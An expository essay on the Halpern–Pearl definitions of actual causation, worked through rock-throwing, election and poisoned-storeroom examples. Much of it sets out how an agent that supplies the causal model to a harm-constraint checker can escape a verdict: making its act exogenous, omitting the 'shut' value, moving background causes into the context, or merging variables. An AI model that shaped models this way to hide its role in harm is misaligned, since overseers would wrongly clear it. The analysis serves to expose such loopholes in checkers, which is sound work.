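# How an agent's own action can drop out of a causal verdict through the choice of model variables

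## Causal models and the rule that only endogenous variables can be causes

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about, as when faulty brakes caused yesterday's crash. General causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", concerns what tends to produce what. Courts rely on judgments of actual causation when they assign liability, and engineers do so when they trace a system failure to its source. Philosophers have tried to define actual causation since Hume. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that many later authors have used or tried to refine. It yields a verdict only relative to a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that connect them.

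Suppose a rule forbids an agent (a person, a company or a piece of software) from causing harm, and the agent builds the causal model that others use to check its conduct. The Halpern–Pearl definitions allow only a model's endogenous variables to be causes, and whoever builds the model decides which variables are endogenous. The agent can therefore exclude its own act from the possible causes. Those checking its conduct will then find another cause of the harm, or none, even though the agent did what the rule forbids.

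### What a causal model contains

A causal model M is a pair (S, F), where S is the signature and F is the set of structural equations. The signature is a triple (U, V, R). U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values depend on factors outside the model. V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values follow from the model's equations. R gives every variable in U or V a non-empty range of possible values. For each endogenous variable X, F contains one function that takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value for X. F contains no functions for exogenous variables.

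A stock example from the philosophical literature makes this concrete. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both throw accurately. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. The simplest model of the story has three endogenous variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Something outside the model has to settle whether the children throw, so let two exogenous variables, SI and BI, stand for Suzy's and Billy's inclination to throw. The equations are:

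- ST = SI
- BT = BI
- BS = ST ∨ BT

The sign ∨ means "or". A structural equation works more like an assignment in a programming language than like an equation in algebra. It sets the value of the variable on the left and cannot be reversed. If X = Y + U, changing X does not necessarily change Y. For example, if somebody slips a steel sleeve over the bottle, BS becomes 0 but both throws stay as they were.

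A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In the story, the context is SI = 1, BI = 1. Halpern and Pearl mostly confine themselves to acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Solving the equations in that order gives each endogenous variable exactly one value in each context. In the story, these values are ST = 1, BT = 1 and BS = 1.

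An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its equation. The intervention ST ← 0 replaces ST = SI with ST = 0 and keeps the context and every other equation. Suzy is then still inclined to throw (SI = 1) but does not. Solving again gives BT = 1 and BS = 1, so the bottle shatters anyway. This shows why causation is hard to define. Courts often test whether an event is a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test, though nearly everyone would say that her throw broke the bottle.

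Halpern and Pearl define a formal language for these models. Its basic formulas, called primitive events, have the form X = x, where X is an endogenous variable. They can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". A causal formula has the form [Y1 ← y1, …, Yk ← yk] φ, where each Y is an endogenous variable and φ is a primitive event or a combination of them. It is true in a given model and context if φ holds when every Y is set to its stated value. In the rock model, [ST ← 0] BS = 1 is true. SI is not an endogenous variable, so SI = 1 and [SI ← 0] BS = 1 are not formulas of the language and are neither true nor false.

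The Halpern–Pearl definitions all test a candidate cause within a single fixed context. A modeller can also work out what happens in another context, one with SI = 0, but none of the definitions uses that comparison.

### The definition and its three versions

A candidate cause is a conjunction of primitive events, such as ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 (the sign ∧ means "and"). The effect φ can be any combination of primitive events. Write X = x for the candidate, where X may be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M and a context u if three conditions hold:

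- AC1: both X = x and φ are true in M and u.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x in a certain way, on which the versions of the definition differ.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, so that no smaller part of the conjunction satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 is fairly obvious, since an event that did not happen did not cause anything. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

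Candidate causes consist of primitive events, which mention only endogenous variables. Halpern and Pearl (2008) state the consequence in *Causes and Explanations*, the online text of their 2005 journal article: "only endogenous variables can be causes or be caused". In their example, a match sets wood alight. If the model leaves out the oxygen in the air, or represents it by an exogenous variable, oxygen cannot be a cause of the burning. Someone who studies fires on Mount Everest might well make oxygen endogenous, and then its presence could be a cause.

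Most of the definition's content is in AC2. In all three versions, AC2 corrects the but-for test by letting one test whether φ depends on X under a contingency, that is, with certain other variables held at chosen values. The versions differ in which contingencies they allow.

The original version is that of Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, the online copy of their conference paper of 2001. One divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate X and the variables along the causal path to the effect, and W contains the variables off to the side. One may then suppose that the variables in W took any values w at all, subject to two requirements:

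- (a) With W at w and X at some other value x′, φ is false.
- (b) With W at w and X at its actual value x, φ is true, and it stays true if one also puts any selection of the variables in Z back to their actual values.

Requirement (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. Requirement (b) guards against contingencies that do the causal work by themselves.

The updated version of 2005 makes (b) harder to meet. With X at its actual value, φ must now hold even if only some of the variables in W take their supposed values while the rest follow the equations. Halpern and Pearl made the change because of a counterexample that Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. The equation is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C shoots, so A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Intuitively, A's loading of a gun that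 was never fired did not cause the death, but the original version counts it as a cause because, if B = 1 and C = 0, the prisoner dies if A loads and lives if A does not. The updated version also requires that the prisoner die when A loads, C is set to 0 and B is left alone. In that case B does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced this machinery with a much simpler condition, which allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. X = x satisfies AC2 if there is some set W of endogenous variables such that, with W frozen at its actual values, changing X to some x′ makes φ false. Requirement (b) is now unnecessary because it follows from AC1, since setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing and φ still holds.

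The modified version is the strictest of the three, and it often returns a conjunction where the older versions return separate causes. Halpern calls each conjunct part of a cause, and he observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. He also proved that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. The reverse fails, as an example that Halpern takes from Weslake shows. A lamp has three switches, each with the positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two of them are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The original and updated versions count the first switch's position as a cause because, if the second switch were at 1, the lamp would be lit with the first switch at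 1 and dark with it at 0. Under the modified version the first switch's position is not even part of a cause. The other two switches match whatever the first one does, and the position of each of them is a but-for cause by itself.

### Suzy and Billy in three variables and in five

Take first the three-variable model, with BS = ST ∨ BT and both children throwing.

Under the updated definition, Suzy's throw is a cause. With BT in W and set to 0, the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw, so (a) holds. If she throws, the bottle shatters whether BT stays at 0 or returns to 1, so (b) holds. By the same argument with the names exchanged, Billy's throw is also a cause. The equation treats the two throws alike, so no definition could distinguish them in this model.

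Under the modified definition, neither throw is a cause by itself. For ST = 1 to be a cause, the bottle would have to stay whole when ST is set to 0 and some set of other variables is held at their actual values. Billy actually threw, so BT is 1 whether or not it is held fixed, and the bottle still shatters. The conjunction ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is a cause, because setting both variables to 0 makes BS 0, and the pair is minimal, since neither conjunct is a cause alone. Each throw is therefore part of a cause.

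That is a sensible verdict for two rocks that strike at the same moment. It is wrong for the story as told, in which Suzy's rock got there first, and the trouble lies in the model, which has no variable that records the fact. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two endogenous variables: SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact). The five-variable model has these equations:

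- ST = SI
- BT = BI
- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The sign ¬ means "not", so Billy's rock hits an intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In the context where both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Suzy's throw passes the updated test with the same contingency as before, BT = 0. Under that contingency, the bottle shatters if she throws and not otherwise. When she throws, it still shatters if other variables are restored to their actual values, since SH = 1 is enough to break it.

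Billy's throw does not qualify as a cause. Suppose that Suzy did not throw, just as the test of her throw supposed that Billy did not. Requirement (a) holds, because without either throw the bottle survives. Requirement (b) fails, because if we set BT to 1, keep ST at 0, and restore BH to its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle does not shatter. No other choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH has to stay in Z, where we may restore it to 0. For (a) to hold, the contingency must also stop Suzy's rock from hitting. With BH at 0 and Suzy's rock not hitting, the bottle stays whole, which violates (b).

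The modified definition reaches the same verdicts more directly. If BH is held at its actual value of 0 and ST is set to 0, then SH = 0 and BS = 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause on its own. If BT is set to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either, because any conjunction that includes it and makes a difference to the bottle must also include an event that is already a cause by itself, such as Suzy's throw or her rock's hitting. AC3 would then exclude Billy's throw as superfluous.

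| Model | Updated definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables (ST, BT, BS) | Suzy's throw is a cause; so is Billy's | The two throws are jointly a cause; each is part of it |
| Five variables (with SH and BH added) | Suzy's throw is a cause; Billy's is not | Suzy's throw is a cause; Billy's is not, nor is it part of one |

A possible objection is that SH and BH build the verdict into the model, since the equation for BH makes Suzy's hit block Billy's. Halpern and Pearl answer it with a model that indexes variables by time. The bottle is hit at a given time if someone throws then and it is still intact, and it is shattered at a given time if it was already shattered or is hit then. Suzy throws at time 1, Billy at time 2 and nobody at time 3. The equations are the same for every time and do not mention whose rock does what, yet Suzy's throw comes out as a cause of the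 bottle's being shattered at time 3 and Billy's does not. So a model can produce this asymmetry even if the modeller has not already decided whom to blame, but it needs a variable whose value differs according to which throw shattered the bottle. Halpern and Pearl compare this to evidence in court, where a lawyer who wants to show that X's shot killed the victim and Y's did not points to something like the side on which the bullet entered.

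### Acts that the context determines, and acts inside the context

In both models, the context alone determines whether Suzy throws, and when SI = 1 she does. Her throw is still a cause. The test for causation replaces the equation ST = SI with ST = 0 and leaves SI unchanged. A person therefore cannot show that their act was not a cause by pointing out that the context determined it.

An endogenous variable can be a cause even if the context determines its value. In an acyclic model this is true of every endogenous variable, so if it disqualified them, nothing would ever cause anything. Halpern and Pearl give an example in which two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and an exogenous variable represents, among other things, their motives and states of mind. In the context where both intend to start a fire, each dropped match is a cause of the forest's burning down under the updated definition,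 whether one match would have been enough or the fire needed both.

The result is different if the act itself is an exogenous variable. Suppose a modeller drops SI and lists ST among the variables in U. Suzy still throws in the context and her rock still breaks the bottle. But ST = 1 is no longer a primitive event, so AC1 does not apply to it. ST also has no equation for an intervention to replace, and it cannot be in W, which contains only endogenous variables. The difference between the two cases depends only on whether ST is in U or V, not on how free Suzy was or how firmly something outside the model fixed her behaviour.

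Halpern and Pearl illustrate the effect of that division with a story about a hospital. Billy is ill, his assigned doctor forgets to give him his medicine on Monday, and on Tuesday he is still sick. A model with one variable for the Monday treatment and one for Billy's condition makes the doctor's omission a cause, which seems right. But the hospital has 99 other doctors who could in principle have treated him. Their inaction is not a cause in this model, because the model has no endogenous variables for them. Halpern and Pearl place it in the context because it is reasonable to focus on Billy's own doctor. If the model had such variables, all 99 omissions would be causes too. Most people will find the smaller model better, but the formal definition does not favour it over the larger one. The definition also applies in the same way to a model that puts the assigned doctor in the context and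 the other 99 in V.

Halpern makes a similar point about a traffic accident in his survey slides, *Actual Causality*. An engineer blames the road design, a mechanic the brakes, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's depression. He thinks all four answers are reasonable, depending on what one treats as exogenous and what as endogenous.

When only the motive is moved into the context, the act can usually still be a cause, as it was with the arsonists, but there are exceptions. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses Jack and Jill, who live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and do not vote. Jack is a Republican who thinks his vote will make no difference, and Jill is a Democrat who is disgusted by the whole process. Under the updated definition, in the obvious model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican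 victory. Jack's is a cause because, if enough Republican voters had switched sides for one more Democratic vote to decide the election, he could have cast that vote. If the preferences are made exogenous, the only open question is whether each of them votes. Jack's abstention is still endogenous, but he can no longer vote Democratic. If he votes, he votes Republican, which cannot cost the Republican the election, so his abstention is no longer a cause, though Jill's still is. Halpern calls the device "somewhat draconian" and prefers another way of handling the case.

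Other writers use "exogenous" more loosely. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, treats a throw with no explicit causes in the model as exogenous and still counts it as a cause, though he notes that Pearl's full model would make the throw endogenous and let an exogenous variable set its value. The rule that exogenous variables cannot be causes is thus a feature of the Halpern–Pearl formalism, and Halpern and Pearl defend the resulting dependence of causal verdicts on the modeller's choices.

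### The harm constraint and its checker

A harm constraint is a rule that an agent's act must not be an actual cause of a listed harm. Applying it requires a model M, a context u, a primitive event X = x that stands for the act, and a formula φ for the harm. The agent breaches the constraint if X = x is an actual cause of φ in M and u. For Suzy and the broken bottle, X = x is ST = 1 and φ is BS = 1.

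Under the modified definition, a harm constraint must also cover parts of causes. Otherwise, in the three-variable model, the constraint would not apply to Suzy or Billy, because neither throw is a cause by itself, although together they broke the bottle. Nor would it apply to two factories that each release enough poison to kill the fish in a river. In what follows, "cause" in a harm constraint includes "part of a cause" whenever the modified definition is in use.

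A checker is the procedure that applies the constraint to a model. Existing checkers were designed to find out what caused a failure, not to enforce a prohibition. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) presents one for the modified definition, intended to help make software systems accountable when they fail. Checking the definition by brute force is slow because the number of sets W that one might freeze doubles with every variable, and earlier work had managed only models of fewer than 30 variables. The paper considers only variables with two values, translates the problem into propositional logic, and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that make a logical formula true.

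Their formula for AC2 combines the absence of the effect, the context, the opposite of the candidate's actual value, every possible choice of W, and the model's equations. If the solver can satisfy the formula, the candidate meets AC2. A second encoding checks minimality. On their test models, some with more than 4,000 variables, the procedure took less than five seconds.

Computation is thus not much of an obstacle for a checker, at least with two-valued variables. The checker correctly works out what follows from the equations, context and candidate cause it receives, but it cannot compare the model with the events. Ibrahim and colleagues note, as Halpern and Pearl do, that exogenous variables cannot be part of a cause. If Suzy's throw is in V, a checker that receives the five-variable model will freeze BH, set ST to 0 and report a breach. If her throw is in U, nobody can submit it as a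 candidate. The checker then returns no verdict on the throw, and a constraint that penalises only the causes a checker reports will treat Suzy as if the checker had found that her throw was not a cause.

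## Putting the agent's action into the context

An agent controls a valve on a pipe that carries toxic gas into a storeroom. It opens the valve while a worker is in the room, and the gas poisons him. He would not have been poisoned if the valve had stayed shut or if the room had been empty. A harm constraint forbids the agent from causing a poisoning, and a checker applies this constraint to a causal model that the agent supplies.

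### The valve as an endogenous variable

A straightforward model has three endogenous variables: A (the agent opens the valve), W (the worker is in the room) and H (the gas poisons the worker). Two exogenous variables, UA and UW, settle the first two. The equations are:

- A = UA
- W = UW
- H = A ∧ W

In the context UA = 1, UW = 1, all three endogenous variables have the value 1. The intervention A ← 0 gives H = 0, and so does W ← 0. A = 1 and W = 1 are therefore both but-for causes of the poisoning, and so causes under all three versions of the definition. Their conjunction, A = 1 ∧ W = 1, is not a further cause because it fails AC3.

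Under the definition, the poisoning is also a cause of itself, since H = 1 is true and setting H to 0 makes it false. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares the Halpern–Pearl definitions with twelve others that Beckers constructs, and rules this out in his own by requiring that cause and effect not be the same set of variables. The oddity does not affect a harm constraint, because the poisoning is not an act of the agent. The checker tests A = 1, finds that it is a cause and reports a breach. The worker's presence was also a cause, but the agent's act still breaches the constraint, which does not require the act to be the only cause.

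### The same morning with the valve in the context

The agent can submit a different model of the same events. It deletes A and writes UA directly into the equation for H, so that UA now stands for the position of the valve itself:

- W = UW
- H = UA ∧ W

The context is the same as before, and W and H again have the value 1. The worker's presence is still a but-for cause, and it is now the only cause apart from the poisoning itself.

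| Claim about the morning in question | Full model (A endogenous) | Reduced model (valve in the context) |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is in the room, and the gas poisons him | True | True |
| If the worker had been elsewhere, there would have been no poisoning | True | True |
| The worker's presence caused the poisoning | True | True |
| If the agent had been made to leave the valve shut, there would have been no poisoning | True | Cannot be stated |
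| The opening of the valve caused the poisoning | True | Cannot be stated |
| The opening of the valve did not cause the poisoning | False | Cannot be stated |

The two models also agree about W and H in every other context. In both, W equals UW whatever value one gives H. Setting W to 0 gives H = 0 in both models, and setting W to 1 gives H the value of UA in both, because A copies UA in the full model. The full model is thus a conservative extension of the reduced one: it adds a variable and leaves unchanged what the old variables would do under any intervention on them. The reduced model is less informative because it supports every true claim about W and H that the full model supports, but no claim about the agent's act.

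An inspector who tests the agent's equations will therefore find nothing wrong with them. If he keeps the worker out of the room, nobody is harmed, as the equations predict. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. By that standard the reduced model is correct, so any complaint the inspector has must be about the choice of variables.

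Putting the agent's action into the context is not always suspicious. Suppose the valve opens every night to flush the pipes, and a safety officer wants to know why anybody was in the storeroom at that hour. She may reasonably take the open valve as given, as fire investigators take oxygen as given, and ask about the door lock and the shift plan. The reduced model suits her purpose but not a harm constraint, which is meant to judge the event that the model takes as given.

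The agent has not hidden the valve completely, since UA still appears in the equation for H. Beckers describes a routine step that brings it back. Wherever an exogenous variable U does more than fix the value of a single endogenous variable, the step replaces U with a new endogenous variable and adds an equation that sets the new variable equal to U. Applying this step to the reduced model gives the full model again. The step would fail if the agent had gone further and written H = W, because the model would then have no variable for the valve. That equation is correct only on mornings when the valve is open.

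### "Not a cause" and "no verdict"

The five-variable model of the bottle has a variable for Billy's throw, and the throw fails the test for being a cause. In the reduced model, the test cannot be applied to the opening of the valve, because UA = 1 is not a primitive event. The claim that the opening caused the poisoning is therefore not false in this model, and its denial is not true.

A checker can easily lose this distinction. Suppose it tests each of the agent's acts among the endogenous variables against the listed harm and reports a breach if any test succeeds. With the full model, it finds one act, A = 1, and reports a breach. With the reduced model, it finds no acts to test and reports "no breach". "None of the agent's endogenous acts caused the poisoning" is true here only because the model contains no such acts, but a reader who sees "no breach" will assume that the checker examined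 the valve.

Another type of program does not need a list of acts. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) distinguishes checking whether a named event caused an effect from inferring a cause when nobody has named one. The paper's program can infer causes in minutes for models with more than 8,000 two-valued variables. But it too treats exogenous variables as given information that is never part of a cause. If someone asks why the worker came to harm and supplies the reduced model, the only available answer, apart from the harm itself, is that he was in the room. That is worse for the worker than no answer, because it is true and appears to blame him.

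Even with the full model, a program can leave out the agent's action if it stops after finding one cause of maximal responsibility. Ibrahim and Pretschner use the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the smallest number of other variables that must be held fixed. The valve and the worker's presence both have a degree of 1/(1 + 0) = 1, so the program could return only W = 1. A harm constraint therefore needs either all the causes or a direct test of whether the agent's act is a cause.

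The obvious repair is to add a third output, "no verdict", for acts that the model does not represent as endogenous variables. But the reduced model does not list opening a valve among the agent's acts, so to use this output the checker would need another record of what the agent did.

The Halpern–Pearl definitions do not compare contexts, although doing so in the reduced model would reveal the valve's importance, since the equation gives H = 0 when UA = 0 and UW = 1. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) explain that someone who compares contexts is uncertain about the context and is asking what would have happened if it had been different.

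Halpern and Pass also offer a way to bring such comparisons into the definition, by generalising the modified version to any formal framework that has counterfactuals. Roughly, an event is a cause if there is some true statement C such that, had the event not happened while C still held, the effect would not have happened. If the framework's language can mention exogenous variables, the event can be UA = 1 and C can be "UW = 1 and W = 1". With the valve shut and the worker still in the room, nobody is harmed, so the opening of the valve satisfies the central condition.

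They show a drawback of this approach with the rock-throwing story. In their model, a single exogenous variable determines whether Suzy and Billy throw. Suppose the situation closest to the actual one is that neither throws. Then the bottle would have survived without Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause even though his rock never touched the bottle. They can block this result by adding the actual context to C. The valve would raise the same difficulty if one shift plan determined both when it opens and when the worker is in the room. Anyone who wants verdicts on exogenous variables has to say what else stays the same when the context changes.

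### A valve that cannot be shut

Suppose the checker rejects any model in which the agent's act is exogenous. The agent can comply and still avoid a breach, because it also chooses A's range of possible values. Let the real valve have three positions: 0 for shut, 1 for fully open and 2 for half open. Half open still lets in enough gas to poison someone, so the correct equation is H = 1 if W = 1 and A is 1 or 2. The agent has opened the valve fully, so A = 1.

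If the range of A contains all three positions, the intervention A ← 0 gives H = 0 and the act is a but-for cause. But the agent submits a model in which A can only be 1 or 2, and in that model opening the valve is not a cause under any of the three definitions. The modified definition requires that some permitted change to A prevent the poisoning, and the only permitted change is to half open, which also poisons the worker. The original and updated definitions also let one suppose that the worker was elsewhere, but then nobody is poisoned with the valve fully open either. This violates requirement (b), that the harm still occur when the candidate cause has its actual value.

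This time the checker ran its test and wrongly returned a negative verdict, even though the model's equation is correct for both positions it covers. "Not a cause" is a claim about every alternative in the range, so leaving one out can make the claim true in the model. Whether such a model counts as accurate depends on which possibilities it has to cover.

The equations alone cannot settle that. In an example Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. In a model with one variable for the switch, throwing it cannot be a cause of the arrival, because the train arrives whichever way the switch is set. The agent's valve model likewise has one act with two settings that lead to the same outcome. But unlike the switch, which really has only two settings,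 the valve can also be shut, and one has to look at the valve to know that.

The verdict in the train example also depends on the model's other variables. If Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for whether the right track is blocked, throwing the switch can count as a cause after all under the updated definition, because if that track were blocked, the train would not have arrived unless the switch had been thrown. The modified definition does not allow this contingency, because the track was in fact clear.

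Halpern and Hitchcock advise choosing a variable's range to suit the other variables in the model. Their example is a homeowner whose front door is stuck. To model whether the door opens, a variable with two values, a solid push and no solid push, is enough. If the house also has an alarm that goes off at the slightest push, the variable needs three values, to distinguish a gentle push from no push. By the same reasoning, "fully open" and "half open" might be enough for a model of how quickly the storeroom fills with gas. A model of whether the worker is poisoned at all also needs the value "shut", since the poisoning depends on the difference between shut and either of the other two.

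The advice is less helpful when the agent has also chosen the other variables. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a variable can presuppose a particular value of another. If a model has a variable for whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or goes on living, both values presuppose that he was born, so Halpern and Hitchcock deny that such a model can make his birth a cause of his death. That seems right for Jones. But an agent could define H so that 1 means "the gas in the room poisons the worker" and 0 means "the gas in the room leaves him unharmed". Both values presuppose gas in the room, so the model would have no place for a shut valve, and the agent could use the same argument to defend leaving the valve out.

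Requiring a model to include every possible value of the agent's action does not solve the problem either. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a ticking bomb, which he can defuse by entering a secret 100-digit combination. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right digits instead. Halpern and Pass think it more reasonable to ask what Bob would have done if he had stayed. On this approach, his running away was a cause if he knew the combination, but not otherwise. They concede that with a one-digit combination the Halpern–Pearl verdict is arguably better.

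Asking what the agent would have done instead creates a new loophole in the valve case. Suppose the agent would have opened the valve halfway if it had not opened it fully. The worker would still have been poisoned, so the version of Halpern and Pass's definition that gives their preferred verdict on Bob would not count the full opening as a cause. An agent would therefore do better under this test if its second choice was as harmful as its first. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this, provided that "shut" is in the variable's range, because it requires only that some alternative would have prevented the harm.

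### Putting the background into the context

The agent can also keep its own act, with all its possible values, in the model and move another factor into the context. Beckers gives a simple example in which Y = X ∨ U, U is exogenous, and both X and U are 1. The Halpern–Pearl definitions do not identify X = 1 as a cause of Y = 1, because Y would still be 1 if X were 0, and the definitions do not allow us to suppose that U is 0. If we add an endogenous copy of U, X = 1 becomes a cause (or, under the modified definition, part of one).

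Suppose the worker is in the storeroom all morning and gas also comes in through a cracked pipe, with either source alone enough to poison him. If the crack is an endogenous variable, the agent's opening of the valve is at least part of a cause, and the checker reports a breach. If the crack is in the context, the worker would have been poisoned whatever the agent did with the valve, so the checker properly tests the act and reports that it was not a cause. Adding a third output for acts missing from the model would not catch this case, because the act is in the model.

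The best-known case in which a theorist uses the context in a similar way is that of Jack and Jill, the two non-voters in a Republican district. The example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, and the treatment from Halpern. Suppose the Republican wins by ten votes to one, and Jack and Jill both stay at home. In a model where everyone may vote for either party or abstain, each Republican voter who switches sides cuts the margin of nine by two, and a Democratic vote from Jack would cut it by one. Four switches and Jack's vote together produce a tie, but without any one of these five changes the Republican still wins. Jack's abstention is therefore part of a cause of the Republican victory under the modified definition, and a cause under the other two definitions. The same is true of Jill's.

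Once the context includes the two preferences, only Jill's abstention still counts as a cause. Jack's act is still endogenous, but he no longer has the alternative of voting Democratic, the only one that could have stopped the Republican from winning. This has the same effect as leaving "shut" out of the valve's range.

Halpern finds the result fairly reasonable. He notes that an analyst explaining a close vote in Congress points to the swing voters, not to the staunch supporters of one side. He also puts acts, as well as preferences, into the context when he discusses the American presidential election of 2000. Many people say that the third-party candidate Ralph Nader caused Al Gore to lose to George W. Bush. Nobody says that Gore caused Nader to lose, yet a simple model treats the two claims alike. If a large enough share of the Bush and Gore voters would never have changed their minds,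 a modeler can put their votes into the context. Nader then could not have won whatever the other voters did, while Gore still could have. This agrees with what people say, but the model gives no verdict on the committed voters, who made up most of the electorate.

He thinks the device is too blunt because it ignores how strongly somebody holds a preference, and he asks when a preference should count as exogenous rather than endogenous. There is no natural answer, which matters more when the person who draws the line also benefits from it. Jack could call his Republican loyalty fixed, and an agent could say the same of its policy of opening the valve each morning.

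Halpern prefers to keep the preferences out of the context and to rank the alternatives by how normal they are. A Democratic vote would be highly abnormal for Jack and quite normal for Jill. If only alternatives at least as normal as the actual situation count, Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not. If the ranking grades causes instead, both abstentions are causes and Jill's is a much better one. Someone would have to set a threshold for a harm constraint based on these grades.

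A verdict is easier to contest when it depends on the ranking than when it depends on the context, because the alternative stays in the model and one can argue about its rank. In the valve case, the rank is open to argument because Halpern and Hitchcock count both frequency and rules among the things that make a situation normal. If the agent opens the valve every morning, a morning with the valve shut is unusual, and on the strict use of the ranking the act is not a cause. If the site's rules forbid opening the valve while someone is in the room, the morning with the valve shut is more normal, and the act is a cause.

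## Merging and recoding variables

The agent can also drop its act from the verdict by describing the morning with variables coarser than the events, so that its act shares a variable, or one value of a variable, with something else. This doesn't require moving anything into the context. Suppose the storeroom has a second valve, which a human colleague controls, and either valve alone lets in enough gas to poison the worker, who is in the room all morning. The agent opens its valve, the colleague leaves hers shut, and the gas poisons the worker.

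### One variable for two valves

A model that keeps the two operators apart has the variables V1 (the agent opens the first valve), V2 (the colleague opens the second) and H (the gas poisons the worker):

- V1 = U1
- V2 = U2
- H = V1 ∨ V2

In the context U1 = 1, U2 = 0, setting V1 to 0 gives H = 0. The agent's act is a but-for cause and the checker reports a breach. The agent submits a shorter model, in which G stands for "somebody releases gas into the storeroom":

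- G = U1 ∨ U2
- H = G

Apart from the poisoning itself, G = 1 is the only but-for cause of the poisoning. But it is not an act of the agent or the colleague, since G would also be 1 if the colleague alone had opened a valve, or if both of them had. The checker therefore identifies the cause of the harm but cannot attribute it to anyone.

Merging several things into one variable sometimes produces a false model. The standard example is total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol, to see the effect on heart disease. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so the result of raising the total depends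 on which type a diet raises.

The variable G does not have this defect. The worker is poisoned whichever valve an inspector opens to set G to 1, and is safe if the inspector shuts both. The model would be false only if the valves had different effects, for instance if the colleague's valve released compressed air. Testing the equations therefore detects a merger of acts with different effects, but not a merger of two equally deadly acts.

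*The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* argues that disjunctive variables like G, which are true if one thing or another happens, also create a problem for James Woodward's definition of an intervention, which many accounts of causal models rely on. It argues that ideas about causal powers can help to solve this problem. G creates a more practical difficulty for a harm constraint, because the constraint is about what one operator did and G does not record that.

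### Values that overlap or lump together

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example in which merging two variables stops Suzy's throw from counting as a cause. The five-variable model of the rock-throwing story has separate variables for the two hits, SH and BH. They replace these with a single variable, here called K, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. Some rock hits the bottle whichever value K has, so the bottle always shatters (BS = 1). The shattering therefore doesn't depend on Suzy's throw in any contingency, and her throw is not a cause under any of the three definitions.

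They attribute the problem to the two values not being mutually exclusive, since both rocks could hit the bottle, or neither. Strictly, these are two faults, because the values overlap when both rocks hit and omit the case where neither does. The omission keeps Suzy's throw from counting as a cause, because the bottle cannot survive in the model. It also makes the model easy to refute, since the bottle would stay whole if both children stayed home, contrary to the equations.

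Repairing both faults is not enough. Let K have four mutually exclusive and exhaustive values: neither rock hits, only Suzy's hits, only Billy's hits, or both hit. The bottle shatters unless neither rock hits. Under the updated definition Suzy's throw is now a cause, but so is Billy's, because if Suzy does not throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Billy throws. In the five-variable model, requirement (b) defeated this argument because one could restore BH to 0 while Suzy's rock was also missing, and the bottle would then survive. Here the only actual value to restore is "only Suzy's hits", which shatters the bottle. Under the modified definition each throw is part of a cause, so the verdicts are those of the three-variable model. Halpern and Hitchcock also remark that a single variable does not allow independent interventions on the two hits, and this limitation therefore matters more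 than whether the variable's values are exclusive.

Some mergers fail more visibly because they leave the model's equations with no solution. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock simplify from Jonathan Bennett, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes he will start a fire. With one variable F for "there is a fire at some time" and C for "he goes camping", the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which contradict each other. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June removes the contradiction.

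A variable can also be too coarse because one of its values lumps different acts together. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the stuck door and its sensitive alarm, P is 1 for a solid push and 0 otherwise. Then P = 0 covers both a gentle push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which does not, so no equation gives the alarm's state from P.

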